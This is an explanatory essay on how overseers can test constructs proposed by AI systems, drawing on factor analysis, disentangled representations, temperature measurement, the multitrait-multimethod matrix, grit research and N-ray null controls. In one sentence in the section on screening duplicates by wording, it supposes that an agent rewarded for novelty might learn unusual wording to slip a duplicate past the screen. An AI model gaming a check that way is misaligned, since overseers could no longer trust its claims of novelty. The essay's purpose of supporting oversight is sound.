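Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 16 abilities in 1,000 people. When the abilities' limits were unrelated and no ability helped another, the final scores were uncorrelated. They then imitated a general factor by making the limits correlate at about 0.5, and a one-factor model fitted the scores well. Finally, they made the limits unrelated again but let the abilities help one another, with every weight set to 0.05. The scores again correlated at about 0.5, and a one-factor model again fitted well, with high loadings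 for every ability.

This happens because, with those weights, the equation makes each ability end up proportional to its own limit plus one fifth of the sum of all 16 limits. That sum is the same for all of a person's abilities, so it makes them correlate even though the simulation included no common resource. Mutualism can also reproduce the table of four tests exactly, using four abilities with unrelated limits. One solution needs only weights between 0.06 and 0.27.

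If clean lakes also had more species and recovered faster from shocks, a factor analysis would yield a general factor of lake quality. Biologists would not have to look for a substance called quality, because they already know that the parts of an ecosystem affect each other. A surgical patient's organs also affect each other. A fever raises the heart rate, so temperature and heart rate may return to normal together even if no underlying reserve causes both to recover.

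### Evidence that could separate the three

A mutualism model with equal weights is equivalent to a one-factor model with equal loadings. But Van der Maas and colleagues point out that if abilities help each other only around a ring, no factor model gives the same correlations. *Measuring mental capacity*, a 2013 paper by Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary, concludes that Thomson's model and Spearman's are statistically indistinguishable, even though they are radically different accounts of how the brain works. Choosing between them requires evidence other than a table of correlations from one round of testing.

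Finer measurement might distinguish Thomson's account from mutualism. If researchers could measure Thomson's elements one at a time, the correlations would disappear, because they arise only when tests use overlapping sets of elements. Under mutualism, the correlations would remain, because the abilities themselves have become correlated by adulthood. However, it is hard to know when a test is fine enough to isolate one element.

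Some findings count against Thomson's theory. Critics noted that a few very narrow tests have high loadings, although the theory implies that a narrow test should draw on few elements. Tests of visual scanning and memory scanning correlate strongly despite seeming unrelated, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly. Brain damage also sometimes impairs one ability and spares others that normally go with it. These findings are not much of a problem for mutualism, because an ability can depend on another while it develops and work separately afterwards.

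A study published in 1949 found essentially no correlation between test performance in the first three years of life and at 18, but the correlation rose to a high level during later childhood. Mutualism predicts this pattern, because in that model people's starting levels do not affect where they end up. A strong general factor in infants would count against mutualism. Childhood data can hardly count against *g*, since theories of *g* make few claims about development. This makes mutualism easier to refute, which is a point in its favour.

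The best evidence for *g* would be a measurable quantity, such as the speed of nerve signals, that correlated perfectly with it. Van der Maas and colleagues say that finding such a quantity would be the surest way to refute their model. Researchers have searched for a century and found interesting correlations, but no perfect one.

Researchers can also test whether a factor causes the scores by examining how outside influences affect them. VanderWeele (2024), in *The Paradoxes, Perplexities, and Power of Factor Analysis*, points to a statistical test that can reject a causal reading of a factor model. For example, if better nutrition improves the four scores only by raising *g*, it must improve them in the ratio of their loadings, 8 : 7 : 6 : 5. Any other ratio means that nutrition affects at least one test by another route, or that the factor is not the cause. But the right ratio would not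 prove Spearman correct. A diet that improved all of Thomson's elements equally would give the same ratio, because the expected improvement in each standardised score is proportional to the square root of the number of elements it uses.

A notebook page, *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*, suggests giving people the same four tests many times and averaging each person's scores on each test to remove the noise. If only *g* remains, people's averages on the four tests should fall along a straight line, whereas Thomson's model allows them to scatter in every direction. This check works only if the part of a score that *g* does not explain is momentary noise, because a lasting talent for one particular test would also scatter the averages.

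An overseer should therefore have the AI system fit rival models to the same data and identify a new observation that the models predict differently. An agent can write and fit a dozen such models in an afternoon. If they all fit, the fit is no reason to prefer the proposed construct to its rivals.

### Many sets of scores for one factor

Even if Spearman was right and we knew the loadings exactly, the four tests would not determine how much *g* each person has. Statisticians call this *factor indeterminacy*. It would remain even if researchers tested the whole population because, as Steiger stresses, it has nothing to do with small samples.

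The tests determine part of each person's factor score. How large a part depends on R², the squared multiple correlation, which is the share of the variation in *g* that the best weighted combination of the tests can predict. For one factor:

S = Σ λ² / (1 − λ²)
R² = S / (1 + S)

The four loadings give:

S = 0.64/0.36 + 0.49/0.51 + 0.36/0.64 + 0.25/0.75 = 3.634
R² = 3.634 / 4.634 = 0.784

The remaining 0.216 of the variance could be anything unrelated to the tests, so long as it has the right size. Take one set of values for this arbitrary part and add it to the predicted part. Then reverse its sign for every person and add it again. Both sets of scores have a variance of 1, both have exactly the required correlations with the tests, and both fit the model perfectly. The correlation between them is the variance they share minus the variance on which they are opposed:

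0.784 − 0.216 = 2 × 0.784 − 1 = 0.57 (rounded)

This is the lowest possible value. At this value, if scores are normally distributed, about three people in ten are above average on one set and below average on the other. Two sets with unrelated arbitrary parts would correlate 0.78. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (2026) derives the corresponding minimum for models with several factors.

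Adding tests reduces the indeterminacy, as defenders of factor analysis point out. Four more tests with the same loadings would raise the minimum to 0.76. Steiger objects that this assumes the new tests measure the same factor, which is part of what researchers wanted to find out. Steiger also argues that any actual study still has the indeterminacy of the tests it used. Waller (2023), in *Breaking Our Silence on Factor Score Indeterminacy*, adds that few textbooks mention the problem, so many researchers do not know about it.

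How much this matters depends on how the scores are used. The predicted part correlates 0.89 with every possible set of factor scores, which may be good enough for studying differences between groups but is a weak basis for telling one patient that he has an unusually low reserve. An overseer should ask for R² whenever an AI system assigns individuals scores on a latent variable, and should be wary if R² is below about 0.5, because two perfectly fitting sets of scores can then correlate negatively.

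### Variables that neural networks learn

Models with two or more factors also have what Steiger calls rotational indeterminacy. Infinitely many tables of loadings reproduce the same correlations equally well, and each defines different factors. The American psychologist Louis Thurstone dealt with this by choosing the simplest table, in which each test loads on few factors. Steiger asks why the world should be simple in that way.

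Neural networks have the same problem more severely, because they can combine variables in curved as well as straight-line ways. Many researchers hoped that a network trained on unlabelled images would find the separate variables behind them, such as an object's shape, size and position. They call a representation *disentangled* if each of its numbers follows one such variable. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that learning such a representation from unlabelled data is impossible without assumptions about both the method and the data.

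Their proof starts from any set of two or more independent hidden variables. There are infinitely many ways to convert these into new variables that mix all the old ones together, yet have exactly the same distribution and generate the same observations. A method that uses only the observations cannot determine which set produced them.

Two independent variables with normal distributions show how this works. Call them A and B, each with a variance of 1, and define:

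U = (A + B) / √2
V = (A − B) / √2

U and V are also independent, normal and of variance 1, so describing every image in terms of U and V fits exactly as well as describing it in terms of A and B. But if A is size and B is brightness, U and V are each a blend of the two, which no one would recognise as a property of the object. This substitution is easy with normal distributions because rotating these variables leaves their joint distribution unchanged, but Locatello and colleagues proved that it is possible for other distributions too.

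They also ran an experiment, training more than 12,000 networks on seven image collections whose true variables they knew. They used six methods, six settings for each method and 50 random starting points. The choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variation in how well networks separated the variables. Method and setting together explained 59 per cent. The rest came from the random starting point, which often led a network with a bad setting to outperform one with a good setting.

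The most important result for an overseer is that quality of fit did not identify the good networks. Locatello and colleagues looked for a score that needed no labels, such as how accurately a network rebuilt its images, and found no clear relation between such scores and success. When they chose a setting using one dataset and one measure of success, then applied it to a different dataset with a different measure, it did at least as well as a random choice only 54.9 per cent of the time. The percentages may not carry over to current systems, because the networks were small and the images artificial, but the proof does not depend on the size of the network.

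### Assumptions that make the variables unique

Locatello and colleagues recommended using data with more structure, especially data ordered in time, for which other researchers had already proved that a method could recover the hidden variables. Later work proved the same for data from interventions and data from several environments. At best, these methods recover the variables but not their order or scale. The example of A and B shows how each kind of data helps.

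Time order can help when A and B change at different speeds. Suppose A changes slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 between its value now and a moment later, while B changes fast, with a correlation of only 0.3. Suppose also that A now is unrelated to B later. Then U now correlates (0.9 − 0.3)/2 = 0.3 with V later, which reveals the mixture. If A and B changed at the same speed, this correlation would be zero and time order would not help.

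Suppose that in a second hospital A varies more, with a variance of 4, while the variance of B stays at 1. A and B are still independent there, but U and V now have a correlation of 0.6. The argument from several environments requires that A and B affect the observations in the same way in both hospitals, so it may fail if the second hospital also uses different scanners.

An intervention that changes A but not B changes both U and V. A description in which each intervention changes one variable is therefore preferable to one in which each intervention changes them all. This requires interventions that affect only one variable at a time, and few drugs do.

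Each of these assumptions about the world could be false, and the model's fit does not test it. When an AI system reports that it has found *the* variables behind a dataset, an overseer can ask which assumption made them unique and what evidence supports it. If the system has only a single snapshot of unlabelled data and no such assumption, its variables are one choice among infinitely many.

### Whether separately trained systems agree

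If many separately trained systems arrive at the same variable, the data might single it out. *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?* (Fu, Liu and Tegmark, 2025) examined whether such agreement occurs among small neural networks that learned mechanics from simulated motion.

The "scientists" were copies of a network that differed only in their random starting values. Each copy had two parts. One learned a single function of position and velocity for each physical system, similar to an energy. The other, which all the systems shared, built 172 candidate terms from that function and its rates of change, and added them up with learned weights to predict acceleration. Physicists have two standard theories of this form, and either can give the correct motion with its own equations. The Hamiltonian is kinetic plus potential energy, and the Lagrangian is kinetic minus potential energy.

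Fu and colleagues trained a network on a weight bouncing on a spring. It predicted the motion well but used about 42 terms of significant size, although one is enough. They then trained 50 networks on each of four systems: the spring, a pendulum, gravity and a relativistic spring. The weights differed greatly between networks, and the learned functions often looked nothing alike. But in most networks one underlying pattern accounted for most of the variation in the terms, and these patterns correlated strongly between networks. They concluded that two AI scientists do agree.

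That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. In these simple systems, the shared pattern reportedly corresponds mainly to the true acceleration. Every successful network has to predict acceleration, so much of the agreement is in the networks' predictions rather than in the theory behind them.

A larger, more informative experiment gave 1,000 networks six systems, adding one at a time. On the spring and the pendulum, more than 90 per cent of the networks learned a function that resembled the Hamiltonian. Once the gravity system was added, they shifted towards the Lagrangian. In a separate test on a double pendulum, the Lagrangian accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in the relevant terms, compared with 73 per cent for the Hamiltonian. For the relativistic spring, the two were almost equal, at 99.99 and 99.95 per cent.

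If the experiment had stopped at the pendulum, an observer would have seen near-unanimous support for a description that most of the networks later gave up. The final agreement is also partly a result of the design. Fu and colleagues supplied positions and velocities, but Hamilton's equations need momentum, so the networks could not form an accurate Hamiltonian description of the harder systems. They acknowledge that this makes the shift not very surprising, and that different starting values are only a stand-in for different scientists. All 1,000 networks had the same structure, candidate terms and data. These shared features alone can produce agreement, just as shared training can make AI systems make the same errors.

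The disagreements were more useful. Some networks that had predicted the spring accurately failed on the pendulum, others on gravity, and others on the relativistic spring. Because these networks had fit the earlier systems well, only testing them on a new system showed that their theories were wrong.

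## Agreement between measures and difference from known constructs

When several models fit the same data, an overseer can ask for a second way of measuring the proposed construct. Agreement between different measures of one construct is *convergent evidence*. An overseer also needs *discriminant evidence*, which shows that the new measures do not agree too closely with measures of something else. Both are hard to interpret without a trusted measure to start from, which nineteenth-century physicists lacked for temperature.

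### Thermometers with nothing to check them against

Suppose someone marks mercury, alcohol and water thermometers at 0 in freezing water and at 100 in boiling water. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one 26, because the liquids expand differently. To find out which liquid expands evenly, a physicist would have to compare each liquid's volume with the true temperature, which requires a thermometer already known to be right. The philosopher Hasok Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). NYU's lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, reproduce many of the historical measurements.

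In the 1770s the Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc tried to get round the problem by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating how warm each mixture should be. On a scale from 0 for melting ice to 80 for boiling water, a mixture calculated to be at 40 read 38.6 on a mercury thermometer, 33.7 on an alcohol one and 19.2 on a water one. De Luc concluded that nature had provided mercury for making thermometers. But he had assumed in his calculations that every degree of warming takes the same amount of heat. The English chemist John Dalton, whose theory of heat contradicted this, thought such mixtures were of little use until somebody had settled whether the assumption was true.

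In the 1840s the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault set a more modest test, which needed almost no theory of heat. If a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, thermometers of that type must at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5 °C and one made of ordinary glass read 354 °C. Air thermometers did much better: Regnault filled two with air at different densities, and they never differed by more than 0.3 degrees up to about 340 °C.

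The test assumes that a real physical property has no more than one value in a given situation, which Chang calls the principle of single value. Two mercury thermometers that disagree in the same bath cannot both be right, so mercury thermometers as a class cannot be trusted at high temperatures.

But as Granados Mateo explains in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, Regnault's results showed only that air thermometers behaved more consistently than their rivals, not that they were right. If we square every reading on an air thermometer and divide by 100, the new scale still has 0 at freezing and 100 at boiling, but 50 becomes 25. Any two thermometers that agreed exactly on the old scale also agree exactly on the new one, yet the two scales cannot both give the true temperature. Agreement among air thermometers is therefore no evidence that air expands evenly, and the NYU notes confirm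 that Regnault never established that it does.

Regnault was also fortunate to get a clear answer. At about 320 °C, a thermometer filled with a sulphurous gas read almost 3 degrees lower than one filled with air. If thermometers filled with that gas had also agreed with one another, the test would have given no reason to prefer air.

Physicists gained more confidence in temperature measurements when instruments that work in different ways agreed. The French physicist Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, which uses the voltage between two metals. All gave around −40 °C. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined an absolute temperature that did not depend on any particular substance, and experiments with gases connected the definition to actual thermometers.

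An AI agent can easily run the equivalent of Regnault's test. It could calculate recovery reserve, the imaginary hospital score, once from odd-hour readings and once from even-hour readings. If the two scores disagreed badly, the overseer could reject the measure at once. Agreement wouldn't validate the measure, because both scores might be tracking how often the nurses took readings.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

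*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) turned the comparison of measures into a general procedure. Marsh et al. (2026), who work on an extended version, describe the paper as still highly cited. It starts from the observation that every score reflects both the trait the test is meant to measure and the effects of the method, such as a teacher's tendency to rate a likeable pupil highly on everything. Reliability is agreement between measures of the same trait that use methods as similar as possible, while validity requires agreement between measures that use methods as different as possible. The two lie on a continuum, and agreement between the odd and even hours in the hospital is close to the reliability end.

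To separate trait from method, researchers need at least two constructs and at least two methods, and they need every correlation among the resulting measures. Suppose a doctor suspects that recovery reserve is only another name for robustness, the opposite of the frailty that hospitals already assess. Researchers score the same patients on both constructs, once from hospital records and once from a physiotherapist's examination, and get these invented figures:

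| | Reserve, records | Robustness, records | Reserve, examination | Robustness, examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve, records | (0.90) | | | |
| Robustness, records | 0.60 | (0.90) | | |
| Reserve, examination | 0.55 | 0.50 | (0.90) | |
| Robustness, examination | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | (0.90) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, the correlation of each measure with a repetition of itself.

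Campbell and Fiske first required that two measures of the same construct, made by different methods, have a correlation clearly above zero and large enough to justify further investigation. Here the correlation is 0.55, which many researchers would consider a good result.

That figure must also be higher than the correlations between measures that share neither a construct nor a method. Campbell and Fiske found that published measures often failed this requirement. Recovery reserve passes narrowly, by 0.55 to 0.50.

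Next, the correlation of 0.55 between the two measures of reserve has to be higher than the correlation between *different* constructs measured by the *same* method. Recovery reserve fails this test because that correlation is 0.60. A patient's reserve score from the records predicts their robustness score from the records better than it predicts their reserve score from the examination. Whatever the two record-based scores have in common, such as the schedule of readings on each ward, affects them more than whatever is distinctive about reserve.

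Finally, the pattern of correlations among the constructs should be the same whichever methods produced the scores. This check requires at least three constructs, because two have only one correlation between them.

We can work out the reason for the failure if we assume that the effects of construct and method add up and that the two methods have nothing in common. The construct then accounts for 0.55 of the variance in each score. Measures that share neither construct nor method correlate at 0.50, and they can do so only because the constructs themselves correlate, so the correlation between reserve and robustness is 0.50 / 0.55 = 0.91. Sharing a method adds 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 to the correlation between measures. On these figures, reserve is nearly the same thing as robustness, so the agent has renamed an existing construct.

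If the table had shown 0.25 instead of 0.50, the constructs would correlate only 0.25 / 0.55 = 0.45, and the shared method would account for 0.35. Reserve would still fail the comparison with 0.60, but mostly because of the instruments. An overseer could then reasonably ask for better measures of reserve before giving up on it.

Campbell and Fiske's real examples were mostly discouraging. The best known is a test of social intelligence that Robert L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Its three parts covered memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognising people's mental states. They correlated 0.30, 0.23 and 0.31 with one another, an average of 0.28. Their average correlation with the *unlike* parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness (memory with vocabulary, for example) was higher, at 0.33. The social intelligence test therefore gave no sign of measuring anything separate from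 mental alertness.

A study of attitudes shows that a single method can mislead. In interviews, people's attitudes to their fathers and to their bosses correlated 0.64, which looks like good evidence for a general attitude to authority. The same people also described both figures using a checklist of traits. When one attitude was measured by interview and the other by checklist, the two attitudes correlated only 0.08 and 0.19, depending on which was measured by which method. The interview and checklist measures of attitude to the boss correlated −0.10. An agent that had only the interviews might well have proposed "attitude to authority" as a construct.

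Failing to exceed the within-method correlations does not prove that a construct is unreal, since Campbell and Fiske thought most measures of individual differences failed this test. In some of the best data they could find, trainee clinical psychologists rated themselves, and teammates who had lived with them for six days also rated them. Even for the four traits with the best record, such as assertiveness, the correlations between the two sets of ratings were only 0.31 to 0.46.

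### How many methods an overseer needs

The correlation between two methods of measurement cannot show how good each one is. A correlation of 0.40 might come from two mediocre methods, or from a good one and a poor one. Schimmack (2021), in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, therefore calls for at least three independent methods. The paper includes data in which mothers, fathers and teachers rated how well children with symptoms of attention deficit listen. The correlations were 0.558 between mothers and fathers, 0.450 between mothers and teachers, and 0.436 between fathers and teachers.

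If the child's listening is the only thing the ratings share, each correlation is the product of two loadings, as in Spearman's model of intelligence. The share of the mothers' ratings that reflects the trait is then:

0.558 × 0.450 / 0.436 = 0.58

The same calculation gives 0.54 for fathers and 0.35 for teachers. But parents live with the same child and talk to each other, so some of what they share is probably opinion, and the formula attributes it to the child. With only three methods, as with three mental tests, there are also no spare data to test the assumption that the methods agree only because of the child. This worry would be more serious with three AI models that score the same hospital notes.

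The raters also judged how organised each child was. When the same rater judged both listening and organisation, the two correlated at 0.56 to 0.70. Between different raters, the average correlation was 0.48 for listening, 0.36 for organisation, and 0.40 for listening with organisation. In a statistical model that accounted for rater effects, the estimated correlation between the two underlying traits was 0.99. Schimmack concludes that psychologists cannot treat these items as distinct symptoms, even though the words plainly mean different things.

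Applying the matrix to an AI proposal usually requires collecting data that the agent did not have. The physiotherapist has to examine patients, and somebody has to design the examination without simply copying the agent's formula.

### Two definitions of mass in AI-Newton

AI-Newton, the system that rediscovers mechanics from simulated experiments, does part of this work itself. Its designers gave it 46 experiments with balls, springs and similar objects, and added noise to the data. In a typical run it defined about 90 concepts and found about 50 general laws. Two of its concepts were definitions of mass.

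One definition uses a ball hanging at rest from a spring. The heavier the ball, the further it stretches the spring, so this procedure measures *gravitational mass*, which determines how strongly gravity pulls on something. The other uses a ball oscillating on a spring. A ball that is harder to accelerate oscillates more slowly, so this measures *inertial mass*. If a reference ball stretches the spring by x₀ and oscillates with frequency f₀, the masses of another ball relative to it are:

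gravitational mass = x / x₀
inertial mass = (f₀ / f)²

A ball that stretches the spring twice as far as the reference ball has a gravitational mass of 2. If it also oscillates at 0.71 times the reference frequency, its inertial mass is (1 / 0.71)², which is also about 2. AI-Newton found that the two definitions gave numerically equal results and merged them into one concept.

This is better evidence of convergence than Regnault had for air thermometers, because the procedures rely on different physical effects. The system also detected the match without being instructed to look for it. Overseers will have fewer variables to check if a system can detect when two of its variables are the same.

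But the simulation followed Newton's laws, in which one number sets both a ball's weight and its inertia, so the two definitions had to agree apart from the noise. Isaac Newton had to test that agreement by experiment. MathPages' *Gravitational and Inertial Mass in Newton's Principia* quotes his account of using two equal wooden boxes as pendulums, hung from eleven-foot cords. He filled one with wood and put the same weight of gold in the other, then repeated the comparison with silver, lead, glass, sand, salt, water and wheat. If weight and inertia had not been proportional, the pendulums would have swung at different rates. MathPages notes that this proportionality is an independent empirical fact in Newton's theory. Magnetic attraction, for example, is not proportional to the mass of the attracted body.

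Unlike Newton's experiment, AI-Newton's could not have shown that weight and inertia are not proportional. A more informative trial would simulate a world where lead weighs slightly more than other materials with the same inertia, and test whether the system keeps two concepts of mass. Because the designers already knew mechanics, the published result is mainly evidence that the system can find a known answer.

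Merging is also risky when the data cover a limited range. Mercury and air thermometers agree closely between 0 and 100 °C, so a system with data only from that range might treat them as interchangeable, although they differ by several degrees at 350 °C. An overseer should have the system keep both definitions after a merger, so that someone can separate them if new data require it.

Harder tests of AI-Newton are still to come. Peking University's *PKU Research Team Makes AI System that Autonomously Detects Scientific Laws* (2025) reported that the team was testing whether AI-Newton could uncover quantum theories. Jian's slides *AI Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (April 2026) still presented the rediscovery of known mechanics as AI-Newton's result, and linked "real discovery" to combining the system with language-model agents.

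### One name for two things, two names for one

AI-Newton has to avoid two mistakes that psychologists have named. The *jingle fallacy* is assuming that two things are the same because they have the same name, and the *jangle fallacy* is assuming that they are different because they have different names. Keeping two concepts of mass in a world where they never differ would have been an example of the jangle fallacy. If AI-Newton had merged them in a world where lead behaves differently, one word would have covered two quantities, as in the jingle fallacy.

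Science rewards jangle, the giving of new names to existing constructs, more than it should. A researcher can write a questionnaire in an afternoon and may become well known if others adopt the construct. Showing that it duplicates one of the thousands already published takes much longer and may annoy a colleague. AI agents worsen this imbalance by making constructs even easier to propose.

A construct can be real and still be a jangle, a new name for something already known. If recovery reserve turned out to be robustness, it would be as real as robustness, but doctors might pay for a test they already had, or count evidence about one thing as evidence about two.

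### Grit and conscientiousness

In 2007 the psychologist Angela Duckworth and colleagues introduced *grit*, defined as "perseverance and passion for long-term goals". Questionnaires measure it in two parts, perseverance of effort and consistency of interest. Conscientiousness, one of five broad personality traits in a widely used scheme, already covered being hard-working, organised and dependable. Supporters say grit is different because it concerns effort towards a distant goal, not just the work at hand. *Validation of L2 grit among Chinese EFL high school students* sets out this case and cites studies in which grit predicted success better than conscientiousness alone.

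Credé, Tynan and Harms (2016), in *Much Ado about Grit*, combined results from 88 samples totalling 66,807 people. They found that grit and conscientiousness correlate at about 0.84 after correction for measurement error, so the two share about 71 per cent of their variance (0.84²).

A correlation that high still leaves room for grit to be useful, which is why researchers also look at *incremental validity*, meaning what a new measure predicts beyond the measures already in use. Earlier reviews had put the correlation between conscientiousness and academic performance at 0.21 and 0.23. Take 0.22. If grit were related to performance only through its overlap with conscientiousness, its own correlation with performance should be:

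0.84 × 0.22 = 0.18

The combined estimate for grit was also 0.18. On these figures, an overall grit score adds almost nothing to a prediction of a student's grades that already uses conscientiousness.

Perseverance did better, explaining some of the variation in academic performance even after Credé and colleagues allowed for conscientiousness. For example, a scale that correlated 0.83 with conscientiousness and 0.26 with grades would raise the explained variation in grades from 4.8 to 6.8 per cent. That is a small gain, if it holds up. Credé told Iowa State University (2016) that study habits, test anxiety and class attendance are much more strongly related to performance than grit is, so a school that already records those might gain even less from measuring perseverance.

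Grit may have a jingle problem as well as a jangle problem. Some studies found a strong correlation between its two parts, perseverance and consistency, while others found almost none. If the parts are hardly related, adding their scores gives one name to two traits. Duckworth and a colleague had supported a single overall trait by fitting a model in which grit underlies both parts. Credé and colleagues point out that a model with two correlated parts and no overall trait would fit equally well, because there is only one correlation to explain.

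Grit's reputation also rested partly on an arithmetic mistake. In a study of cadets at the US military academy at West Point, the odds of completing summer training roughly doubled with each standard deviation of grit. Duckworth and her colleague took this to mean that grittier cadets were 99 per cent more likely to finish. But about 94 per cent of all cadets finished, so grittier cadets could not have been almost twice as likely to finish. Credé and colleagues give the example of a completion rate that rises from 95 to 97.5 per cent, which roughly doubles the odds (from 19 to 39) but makes finishing only 2.6 per cent more likely. Overseers should ask an AI system for the actual rates whenever it reports an odds ratio.

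Some of the evidence on grit is favorable. *New wine in an old bottle?* describes the support for its incremental validity as mixed at best, but lists studies that found some support for career success and exercise. In *Grit (effortful persistence) can be measured with a short scale*, grit was still associated with income and working overtime after the researchers removed what it shared with conscientiousness. They considered this a severe test because their three conscientiousness questions were mostly about being industrious, the part of conscientiousness closest to grit.

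Three questions are not many, though, and an incomplete or noisy measure of the old construct can make a duplicate look useful. Suppose that diligence correlates 0.30 with income, and that questionnaires called "conscientiousness" and "grit" both measure diligence and nothing else, each with a reliability of 0.70. One questionnaire explains 0.30² × 0.70 = 6.3 per cent of the variation in income. The two together explain:

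2 × 0.063 / (1 + 0.70) = 7.4 per cent

The second questionnaire improved the prediction only because averaging two noisy measures reduces the noise. A longer conscientiousness questionnaire would have done the same. Latent variable models can correct for random noise, but not for aspects of conscientiousness that none of the questions covered.

The hospital agent has not yet done even the easy version of this test. It adjusted only for patients' age and operation, although hospitals have more information about them. An overseer should have the agent name the closest existing construct, here frailty, and report how much reserve adds to a full frailty assessment. If the agent compared reserve only with a single tick-box for "frail", reserve could look new even if it duplicated frailty.

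### Screening for duplicates by their wording

Credé complained that the questions on the grit scale are "often almost identical" to existing ones, according to Chief Learning Officer's *The Value of Grit Has Been Overly Hyped*. If duplicate scales use similar words, a computer might find them before anyone collects data. The usual method, giving people both questionnaires, is too slow for thousands of scales. One project gives each volunteer a small random selection from a large pool of questions, so that enough people eventually answer every pair of questions. But each new question still needs thousands of respondents.

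A language model can convert a sentence into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. A general-purpose model is not quite suitable for questionnaires, because it may give similar lists to "I finish what I start" and "I never finish what I start". Both sentences are about the same thing, but people who agree with one tend to disagree with the other. Psychologists have therefore trained a model further on pairs of questionnaire items whose correlations they already knew, so that it predicts how people's answers will be related.

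In work published in 2025, they tested such a model on questions it had not seen in training. Its predicted correlations correlated with those in people's real answers at 0.59 for pairs of single questions and 0.84 for pairs of whole scales. Scales are easier to predict because errors on individual questions partly cancel out.

An accuracy of 0.84 means that the wording accounts for about 70 per cent of the differences in how closely pairs of scales are related. That is good enough to shortlist possible matches for a new scale, but not to conclude that the scale is redundant. If a new scale is compared with 5,000 old ones and the model wrongly flags one in a hundred, the list will contain 50 false alarms. Researchers would then give the new scale and the most likely matches to the same people.

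The model also predicts answers to questionnaires, which all share one method. People may answer two sentences alike because the wording is similar, as Campbell and Fiske would have suspected. The ratings of children show the opposite danger, since "listens" and "is organised" share little wording but were almost perfectly correlated once the model accounted for the raters.

This kind of screening should work best for AI proposals when an agent drafts questionnaires or rubrics in ordinary language. Someone could compare fifty drafts of a rubric for economic policy uncertainty with each other and with published ones in a few minutes, and discard the near-copies. The reported accuracy is for questionnaires about people, so it might be lower for rubrics that a model applies to newspapers. A similar search could help with disputes over whether an AI finding was already known. An agent rewarded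 for novelty might learn to use unusual words, which would get a duplicate past the screen.

Wording is a poor guide to what a variable measures when the variable is a formula or a feature inside a neural network. An embedding of the name "Mechanistic Ranking Score" would place it near other terms about mechanisms, regardless of what its formula calculates. A neural network feature has no wording until somebody labels it. In these cases, an overseer can calculate the new variable and the established ones for the same patients or genetic variants and correlate the values. This requires a dataset with good measures of the established constructs, which the records given to an agent may lack.

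## Testing the test with constructs known to be empty

In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays after the University of Nancy. Nobody could see the rays, but observers in a darkened room reported that the rays made a small spark or a line of luminous paint look brighter. According to Hines, in *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?*, at least 30 papers had confirmed the discovery within a year, although laboratories with more sophisticated methods could not reproduce it. A test that considered only how many observers agreed would have favored N-rays.

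The American physicist Robert Wood went to see Blondlot's experiments in 1904. Blondlot used an aluminium prism to spread the rays into a spectrum, and located the bright bands by moving a luminous line across it. In the dark, Wood secretly removed the prism and, according to MIT Libraries (2011), put it in his pocket. The observers kept finding the bands in the same places.

Wood's letter to *Nature*, which Hines reprints, describes other trials of the same kind. Wood asked the observers to use the luminous screen to judge whether he had placed the prism facing left or right, and they were wrong all three times. He also swapped a steel file, which Blondlot believed gave off N-rays, for a piece of wood of the same size and shape, and the observer still saw a dim clock face become clearer. The three wrong answers prove little, because someone guessing would get all three wrong one time in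 eight. The trial with the prism removed is much stronger evidence. If observers report the same bands with and without the prism, their reports give no information about what the prism does, however many people repeat the experiment.

The Spectator (1907) describes a fairer trial that a French journal, the *Revue Scientifique*, had proposed. Someone would seal lead or tempered steel into identical-looking boxes, and Blondlot or his assistants would say which ones held the active material. With eight boxes, four of each kind, a guesser would sort them all correctly only one time in 70. Blondlot refused, on the grounds that the phenomena were "far too delicate for such a trial". The objection was convenient, but real effects can be delicate too, so a fair trial also has to include cases where the effect should appear. The Skeptic's Dictionary repeats a story, absent from Wood's letter, that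 Blondlot's assistant later saw no rays when the apparatus was fully working.

A box of lead is a *null candidate*, something with nothing relevant in it that people put through a test to see whether the test wrongly accepts it. Any test for accepting constructs from an AI system also needs to be tried on null candidates. This should be easier than it was in Nancy, because a computer can produce thousands of empty constructs in minutes.

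### Three rates

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Wu, 2026) defines three rates that describe how well an acceptance test works. The *null acceptance rate* is the share of null candidates that the test accepts. The *positive acceptance rate* is the share of genuine candidates that it accepts. The *consequence agreement rate* is the share of accepted candidates that a separate test supports. This separate test checks something that should be true if the candidate means what its proposer says it means.

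An overseer needs the first two rates together, since a test that rejects everything has a perfect null acceptance rate of zero. Lowering one rate often lowers the other. One of Wu's programs infers a hidden entity when some of a conserved quantity is missing, as physicists inferred the neutrino from energy missing in radioactive decay. In a simulation where the hidden entity carried away 1.200 units, the program estimated 1.192. The program ignores any shortfall below 6 per cent of the input, to avoid inferring a nonexistent entity whenever an instrument is slightly miscalibrated. It therefore misses a real entity that carries away 5 per cent.

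### A variable that is always zero

Wu's clearest example concerns *reductions*, which replace a detailed description of a changing system with a few variables. Physicists use one when they describe a gas by its temperature and pressure instead of the position of every molecule. A natural test of a reduction is *closure*, which means that the variables' future values can be predicted from their current values without the discarded detail. The temperature of a cup of tea passes fairly well, because the current temperatures of the tea and the room are enough to predict how the tea will cool.

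If a variable assigns zero to every state of the system, the law "zero stays zero" predicts its future perfectly. Wu tried this variable on 129 chaotic systems from a public collection, and it passed the closure test on 124. It failed on the other five only because their published equations break down, for example by dividing by zero, at the point that represented zero in the program. When Wu moved that point, the variable passed on those systems too. An AI system that searches for the simplest variable with the most predictable future would therefore choose this one over every real construct.

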